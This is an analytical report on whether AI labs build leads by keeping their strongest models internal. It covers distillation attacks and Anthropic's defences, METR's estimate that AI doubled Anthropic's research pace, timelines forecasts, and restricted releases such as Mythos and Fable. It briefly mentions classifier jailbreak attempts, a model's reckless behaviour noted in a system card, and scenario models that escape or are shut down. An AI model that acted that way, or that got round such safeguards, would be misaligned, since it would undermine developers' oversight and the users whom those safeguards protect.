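Rivals can also catch up by learning how the leader built its model. AI 2027 distinguishes a model's weights, a file of several terabytes on a guarded server, from algorithmic secrets, many of which are simple enough to pass on in conversation. In its scenario, employees of the leading lab, OpenBrain, go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. One spy is still sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing after officials are satisfied that the weights are secure.

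Suppose an important idea leaks after one month and a rival with enough chips needs two more months to train a model that uses it. The leader's advantage from that idea lasts three months, even if the rival would have needed a year to think of it. Keeping the model off the market doesn't extend this advantage, because the idea leaks through people rather than the product. To keep a lead of six months or more, a lab would need much better secrecy than OpenBrain has or an advantage that is hard to copy, such as more chips.

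### Does fear of copying favour withholding?

Outsiders can distil a model that a lab sells. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

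Withholding a model would prevent others from copying it, but this would help the lab's research position more than its sales. Suppose copies appear three months after a release. If the lab delays the release by two months, the copies also arrive two months later, which puts the lab further ahead of the copiers in research. But its product still has only three months on the market before the copies appear, and the lab has lost two months of sales.

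Even the research benefit of withholding a model disappears if another lab sells a comparable one, because copiers can distil that one instead. According to 许, Anthropic similarly warns that, despite its own defences, attackers will move to models that are easier to copy unless other developers protect theirs too. Fear of copying is therefore a good reason to withhold a model only if the lab is well ahead of every other lab selling models.

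A lab can also protect a model from distillation while selling it. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The methods include restricting access to Claude's reasoning, blocking attempts to extract it, and setting tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. 许 reports that the filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, but if it had withheld the model, it would also have lost the revenue from everyone else.

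Cutting the data by 90% doesn't necessarily make the copies much worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and was 64 days behind the public frontier at launch, compared with 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot may have collected its data before the defences were in place, or it may not have needed much. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. Anthropic attributes more of that progress to copying and to loopholes in chip controls, though it competes with these companies and so has an interest in that explanation.

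If the defences hold up, labs will be able to sell a strong model more safely. They will also lose less business by withholding one, because Chinese labs will take longer to offer customers something as good.

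## Does AI used inside labs speed up research enough to build a lead?

A secret model extends a lab's lead only if it speeds up that lab's research more than other models speed up its rivals'. Those rivals have their own internal models and can also buy access to public ones. A lab that doubles its research speed with AI therefore gains less than it would against rivals working without AI.

### What a difference in multipliers is worth

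Let m₁ be the leader's AI R&D progress multiplier, m₂ its nearest rival's, and T the time that passes. The leader's extra progress on algorithms, in months at the normal pace, is

**(m₁ − m₂) × T**

Dividing this by m₂ gives the time the rival would need to make the same progress, and the leader's lead grows by that amount.

| Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Extra algorithmic progress in a year | Added lead |
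|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 4 | 3 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.2 months | 0.3 months |

Doubling both multipliers, from 2 and 1.5 to 4 and 3, doubles the extra progress but leaves the added lead at four months.

If better algorithms account for half of normal progress and both labs add compute at the same rate, six extra months of algorithmic progress equals three extra months of overall progress.

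Secrecy also accounts for only part of the leader's gain over its rival. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 2 times as fast and its rival's 1.5 times as fast, or 1.8 times if the rival can buy the leader's model. Each year, the leader would gain 6 months on its rival by keeping the model secret and 2.4 months by selling it, so secrecy is worth 3.6 months a year. Most of the evidence is about the leader's speedup, and the best of it comes from one company.

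### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees during the review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

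Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't settle the question.

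Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. This figure doesn't measure how fast the other labs are moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

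METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the faster pace continues when the internal models are included. If that is right, people who could see only released models had no good way to tell that Anthropic had sped up.

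### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

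AI has to make individual researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of the whole company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup required. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
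2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months at the faster pace, they might need a speed-up of about 10 to keep it going.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The result is close to Cotra's figure of 10, though Cotra says a number well above or below that is plausible.

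There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, software developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

Counting code has a different problem, which is that the extra code may be less valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant gave the example of a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If that work gets no faster and the team writes only code it needs, even instant coding could at most double its output. An eightfold rise therefore means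 either that the other work has sped up too or that much of the extra code is less valuable. Another participant said their team used AI to test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks AI deserves less of the credit. His objection concerns the compute researchers use for experiments, not the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause. Once he allows for the extra chips a lab gives its faster researchers, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in the formula he uses, so if research compute grows in step with labour, labour gets 55% of the credit. That would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

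It is reasonable to credit AI with the gains from the extra chips when measuring how much it has changed the pace of research, since AI arguably made those chips worth buying. That credit is less persuasive as evidence that secrecy builds a lead, because a rival can buy chips without having the leader's model.

### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

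METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for whether the speed-up will last, but the public can't check it because METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

The redactions also suggest that part of Anthropic's advantage is easy to copy. If a few pages of METR's evidence could help other labs go faster, the speed-up must come partly from methods those labs could learn, as well as from a model they can't use. Anthropic would have to keep both the methods and the model secret to keep its full advantage.

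Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

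### Anthropic's threshold and Google's two answers

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI. The company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects such a pace.

Anthropic first said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's estimate.

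Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

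On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the one in the October report may refer to different periods, since the report could cover only models that existed by then. They may also use different standards. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without making models arrive faster than the old trend, especially if progress would otherwise have slowed. The October statement is better evidence because it refers to a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu didn't say how large the effect was.

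### Have Anthropic's rivals fallen behind?

A year of research at twice the normal pace produces two years of normal progress. If Anthropic's rivals had continued at the normal pace since October 2025, Anthropic would have gained a year of progress on them by October 2026.

Public models show about half the expected gain. In September, OpenAI's newest model was about three months behind Anthropic's in coding. At Anthropic's doubled pace, that gap equals about six months of normal progress.

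OpenAI may have sped up too. Anthropic may have used some of its extra progress to catch up, since Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Or the rest of the gain may be in Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR counted and public comparisons leave out. The forecasts of a widening gap depend on this last explanation accounting for a good part of the difference, but public data can't separate it from the other two.

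### How AI 2027's authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. It later raised that estimate to about 75%, and in August put it at 70 to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, the group moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

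AI was speeding up research less than the AI 2027 scenario had projected. By the end of 2025, the speed-up had only reached about the level the scenario assumed at its start. The scenario then had it rising to a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, this means AI is making algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, well above the scenario's 1.9. This had been the area where reality was furthest behind the scenario, but by this estimate it is now ahead.

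The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Of the group's three forecasters, even the one who expected the fastest progress had a model that gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

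The group had already been moving its forecast dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November the group turned to a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

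| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows down. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

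These forecasts don't independently support METR's findings, because METR's report was the biggest reason for their latest change. They have also moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 to the end of 2029 during the first eight months of 2025, so a few more surprising results could easily move the new dates again. Still, the group's simpler methods, several of which extend trends in Anthropic's data, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

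### What would a three-month-old model cost a rival?

Estimates of how quickly AI is becoming more useful to researchers can be used to calculate roughly how much a lab gains by keeping its best model to itself. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months. At that rate, a model three months older would make them about 1.66 times as fast.

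Suppose the leader has the newest model, its rival has only the one from three months earlier, and both have the same compute for experiments. To be generous to AI, suppose too that all research speeds up as much as programming. The formula that Tadepalli uses then gives these results:

| Speed-up of labour from the newest model | Speed-up from the older model | Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Leader's extra algorithmic progress in a year |
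|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 7.8 months |

Staying three months ahead for a whole year is worth less than two months of algorithmic progress under Kokotajlo's August estimate, and almost eight months under Cotra's estimate of 10. The higher result is probably too high, because part of Cotra's 10 only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Both results also assume the rival has nothing better than the older model.

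In this calculation, the leader's advantage depends heavily on chips. In the lower row, a rival with about 56% more compute for experiments would match the leader's pace despite using an older model. OpenAI had about 40% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, though it didn't spend all of it on research. A lab that is short of chips could keep its best model secret and still be overtaken by a competitor with more of them.

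A shortage of chips could also limit how far research speeds up at any lab. In the same formula, making researchers 100 times faster makes algorithmic progress only about 13 times faster if the supply of chips stays the same. If faster researchers had to wait to run experiments, the gain would be smaller still. The Anthropic researcher who used to skip experiments did so because the code took too long to write, which is some evidence that chips were not the only limit.

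### Can the models choose what to try?

Much of research is open-ended work that METR's finding doesn't cover, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and which results matter. Epoch AI tested this kind of ability in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task when graded by hand. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

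The test also casts some doubt on METR's main tool for measuring Anthropic's acceleration, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. Progress in useful research could therefore be slower or faster than the index suggests.

A model can still speed up an employee without meeting that employee's standard. If it writes the code and runs the experiments while a person chooses among them, its poor judgement does limited harm. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the weakness doesn't appear in every task.

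This defence works for the speed-up METR reported, but less well for the forecasts that extend it. When Lifland and colleagues adjust their model to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up, the adjusted model typically implies that by September 2026 AI was already as good as a median researcher at judging which experiments are worth running. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results, unless choosing experiments at an AI lab is easier for models than the work Epoch AI gave them, or Anthropic's unreleased models have much better judgement than the ones it sells.

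## How have labs released and withheld their strongest models?

Labs seldom say when their own staff started using a model, so most public records of the release lag have an end date but no start date. Claude Mythos Preview is the main exception among recent models. A dash in the table means no date is known or there is nothing to report.

| Model | First known internal use | Restricted access | General release | Release lag | What the public got instead |
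|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months before release | – | March 2023 | About 6 months | An older model, GPT-3.5, until then |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | November 2025 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late-stage training | – | February 2026 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release | – | By May 2026 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 6 weeks to partners | Weaker Opus models, then Fable 5 |
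| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before release | Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | – | Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By mid-July 2026 | – | None planned as of August | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | – | Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Probably 3 months at most | Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards |
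| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 3 September 2026 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | – | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 28 October 2026 | – | – | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | – | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | – | Fable 5.2, with more safeguards |

### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

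OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it. During that time it launched ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. The chatbot amazed millions of people, though it was already well behind what OpenAI's staff could use. This was an ordinary delay of the kind AI 2027 describes for Agent-0 and Agent-1, since the public eventually got GPT-4 itself.

By late 2025, labs were releasing models much more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 by the start of June.

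Frequent releases don't prove that the lag between internal use and release was short. A lab could release a model every ten weeks and still be selling models its staff had used for six months, if it had several in development at once. The internal use of Opus 4.6 snapshots is slightly better evidence, because it suggests that staff began using the model during the last stretch of training. Even so, Anthropic could have taken weeks or months after those snapshots to release the model.

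Customers who bought the newest model soon fell well behind the frontier. Anthropic began selling Opus 4.6 in February, and by the 24th of that month its staff had an early version of Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 42 days after making the first early version available internally. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model was Anthropic's most capable yet and could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because of those abilities. Partners that maintain important software could use the model, but only for cybersecurity.

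Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The company judged that catastrophic risks were still low, and wrote that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. Another lab with the same model might have chosen differently.

Anthropic gave roughly 50 initial partners access through its programme, Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The commonly quoted figure of about 40 organisations excludes the partners Anthropic named, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare.

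This brought the programme to about 200 organisations in two months. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

Project Glasswing resembles the "adaptation buffer" that AI Frontiers recommended in 2025. Its initial partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, telling the software's maintainers and writing fixes. If fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them, a two-month delay may leave many flaws unfixed when similar models reach the public.

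Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later. The two announcements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic meant safeguards that could block attackers without hindering legitimate users, because Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately broad and blocked some harmless requests. Still, readers of the first announcement would probably have expected a longer wait, so a lab's statements about what a release requires are a poor guide to when it will happen.

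Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days, or about three and a half months, before Fable 5 gave the public roughly the same ability outside the areas its safeguards covered. The wait for GPT-4 was six months. But if Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, as METR later estimated, it made about seven months' worth of normal progress in those three and a half months, so the public was about as far behind as it had been with GPT-4.

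### Was this AI 2027's Agent-2?

In April 2026, a year after AI 2027 was published, the forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed the scenario in its *AI 2027 Update*. FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario's timelines forecast and was the most cautious of the groups involved, with a median of 2032 for AI that outperforms a lab's best programmers. The update compared the handling of Mythos Preview with the scenario's line about Agent-2: "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo".

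The comparison partly holds. In both cases a lab built a model that was very good at hacking, used it internally and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's security researchers found that Mythos's hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and AI 2027 explains Agent-1's hacking ability the same way. FutureSearch acknowledged that Mythos fell short of Agent-2, which might have been able to survive outside the company.

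But neither half of the quoted line is true of Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations outside Anthropic were soon using the model, and knowledge of it was not limited to an elite. In AI 2027, about 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, including examples of the model behaving recklessly, and gave the model to outside testers, some of them in government. The system card was the first that the company had published for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

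The timing also differs from the AI 2027 scenario, in which OpenBrain builds Agent-2 in January 2027 and never releases it. Anthropic restricted its model nine months before that date and sold the public a comparable one within nine weeks.

FutureSearch thought Anthropic's openness was lucky, and worried about what other labs might be doing in secret. It expected labs to withhold their best models more often, and the public to learn about the most dangerous abilities from leaks. Although its article found many parallels, FutureSearch moved its own median only one year earlier, to 2031.

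Anthropic's August risk report described a closer match to Agent-2, an unreleased model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release. The risk report came out on 14 August but covered only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public therefore learned about the model about a month late, from the company rather than from a leak.

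### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both have the same weights but different safeguards.

Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests on certain subjects. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

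| Version at launch | Main difference in safeguards | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All safeguards on | Everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted | Project Glasswing partners |
| Version for biology | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, cybersecurity safeguards on | A small number of life science researchers, in the following weeks |

The capability gap therefore depends on the customer's task. Customers writing ordinary software get nearly the full model, but those testing a network for weaknesses get about the capability of Opus 4.8, which scores far below Mythos 5 at developing attacks. Biologists also had limited access at first, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model.

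The launch post named three subjects that set off the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair added a fourth, work that could accelerate frontier AI development. The classifiers for this fourth subject look for narrow tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

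The fourth safeguard is especially relevant to the forecasts. Stix and colleagues expected labs to withhold whole models to keep competitors from using them for research. Anthropic instead sold the model and restricted some of that use, much as Patel later suggested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day, so their release dates show no difference, but a rival lab using Fable 5 for the restricted work would be using an older model. The effect on rivals may be small, since Anthropic designed the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

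The arrangement also depends on the classifiers, because anyone who can reliably defeat them has something close to Mythos 5. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak and failed, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

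### How access widened

Anthropic had no clear timeline in June for opening Mythos 5 to more users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios also noted that OpenAI similarly gave only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its models' cybersecurity abilities.

By September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals as well as organisations. Life scientists could apply through one programme, and security researchers would soon be able to apply through another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that these two models also have identical weights. Any customer could use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had originally blocked.

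Anthropic also put Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Every business on the Claude Enterprise plan could use the product, even without direct access to the model. Mills described this kind of indirect access as a possible future for frontier models, and Claude Security already provided it for code security. More people can therefore benefit from a restricted model than have direct access to it.

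Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November, and security teams could apply for access to Mythos, the less restricted model. Fable, the ordinary version, had nearly caught up with Mythos on some scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

Prices fell at the same time. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. For a million tokens, Anthropic charged $10 for text that customers sent to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and $50 for text that the model wrote. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives customers a much cheaper product by making a smaller model. Anthropic's customers got a stronger model than Mythos Preview for less than 40% of its price, though they had to accept the safeguards.

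Some generally released models still had limits on access. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough computing power to return it to subscriptions. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse, a condition some businesses can't accept. With Fable 5.2, eligible customers could avoid this requirement while Anthropic worked on a way to run the checks on customers' own systems.

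### When the government took Fable 5 off the market

Three days after the launch, the US government cited national security in an export control directive ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models but kept selling its other models.

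Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by the next day. Most customers therefore got lasting access to a model of this class about four months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. The controls, not Anthropic's plans, accounted for nearly three weeks of that wait.

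The government took this model away from customers after the lab had released it, which few of the forecasts anticipated. In Field and colleagues' interviews, people cited government intervention as a reason to expect labs to release their models. Aschenbrenner came closer by focusing on national security, but he expected a government AI project, not an interruption to a commercial product.

AI 2027 anticipated one detail of the real order when it had OpenBrain sideline some of its non-American staff for security reasons in May 2027. Eleven months before that date, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, so it limited internal deployment as well as sales. A government that wanted to narrow the gap between internal and public AI could in principle use the same power to restrict a model that only the lab is using.

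The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A lab that could check nationality might keep serving Americans under a similar order. People in other countries would then face a much longer lag than Americans, and a single figure for the gap would no longer describe either group well.

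### OpenAI shelves a model and Google picks its users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after customers had been due to get GPT-6.1 Astra.

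Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant the public would never get it, but this widened the capability gap only if OpenAI's staff kept using the model, for example for research. If they stopped, OpenAI's best usable model was temporarily no better than the one it was selling. Similarly, in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the gap shrinks when OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4.

Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, was open only to selected users when it appeared on 28 October. It immediately ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

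For a short time, most people couldn't use the best model that Artificial Analysis had tested. Three weeks later, Neon ranked third on the index, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If that ranking still included Carbon, Google had sold the public a model at least as good within a month. Limited access this brief could be a normal staged launch. It looks very different from Project Glasswing, where Anthropic chose partners based on the software they maintain and told them what they could use the model for.

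### How does this compare with AI 2027's sequence?

| What labs did | Real cases | Closest event in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Released the model after a delay | GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Agent-0 and Agent-1 |
| Restricted access | Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 4 Carbon | Agent-3 for allied governments, Agent-5 for officials |
| Sold a version with more safeguards | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | None |
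| Sold a smaller or weaker model meanwhile | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini |
| Shelved the model or never planned to release it | GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's Model 2 | Agent-2 |

AI 2027 expected that, through the end of 2026, the public would get the same model the lab had been using, a few months later. This describes most releases fairly well. The scenario did not foresee that a lab would restrict its best model so early, or then sell the same model with certain abilities blocked. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional lab, controls risk and cost mostly by choosing which model to sell, whereas Anthropic has relied more on choosing which requests the model will answer.

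Anthropic's smaller models also had a different role from OpenBrain's. In the days before Fable 5 was released, Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model most people could use, so for a while Anthropic did sell a weaker model while using a stronger one. But the smaller models that came after Fable 5 were sold alongside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, says the model does not advance the company's frontier. Opus 5 followed on 24 July and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (2026). Either could be distilled from a larger model, since Anthropic calls the practice routine, but customers who wanted the larger model could buy it.

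The launch of Fable 5 does not easily fit OpenBrain's habit of releasing its main models when competitors are catching up. A week earlier, Anthropic had estimated that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so it released Fable 5 while believing it was comfortably ahead. It may have overestimated its lead, because GPT-6 Astra caught up with Fable 5 in coding within three months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, which fits the pattern much better, though the timing could be a coincidence.

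GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer exception to the pattern. OpenAI cancelled a planned release during a close race, even though it had just won a lot of business from Anthropic and had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. OpenBrain, by contrast, sells Agent-3-mini despite the evaluators' warnings.

### How long is the lag now?

An estimate from September 2026 puts the lag at two to six weeks for updates and one to three months for new base models (models trained from scratch). The estimate has no known author, so it is better treated as a range to test than as evidence.

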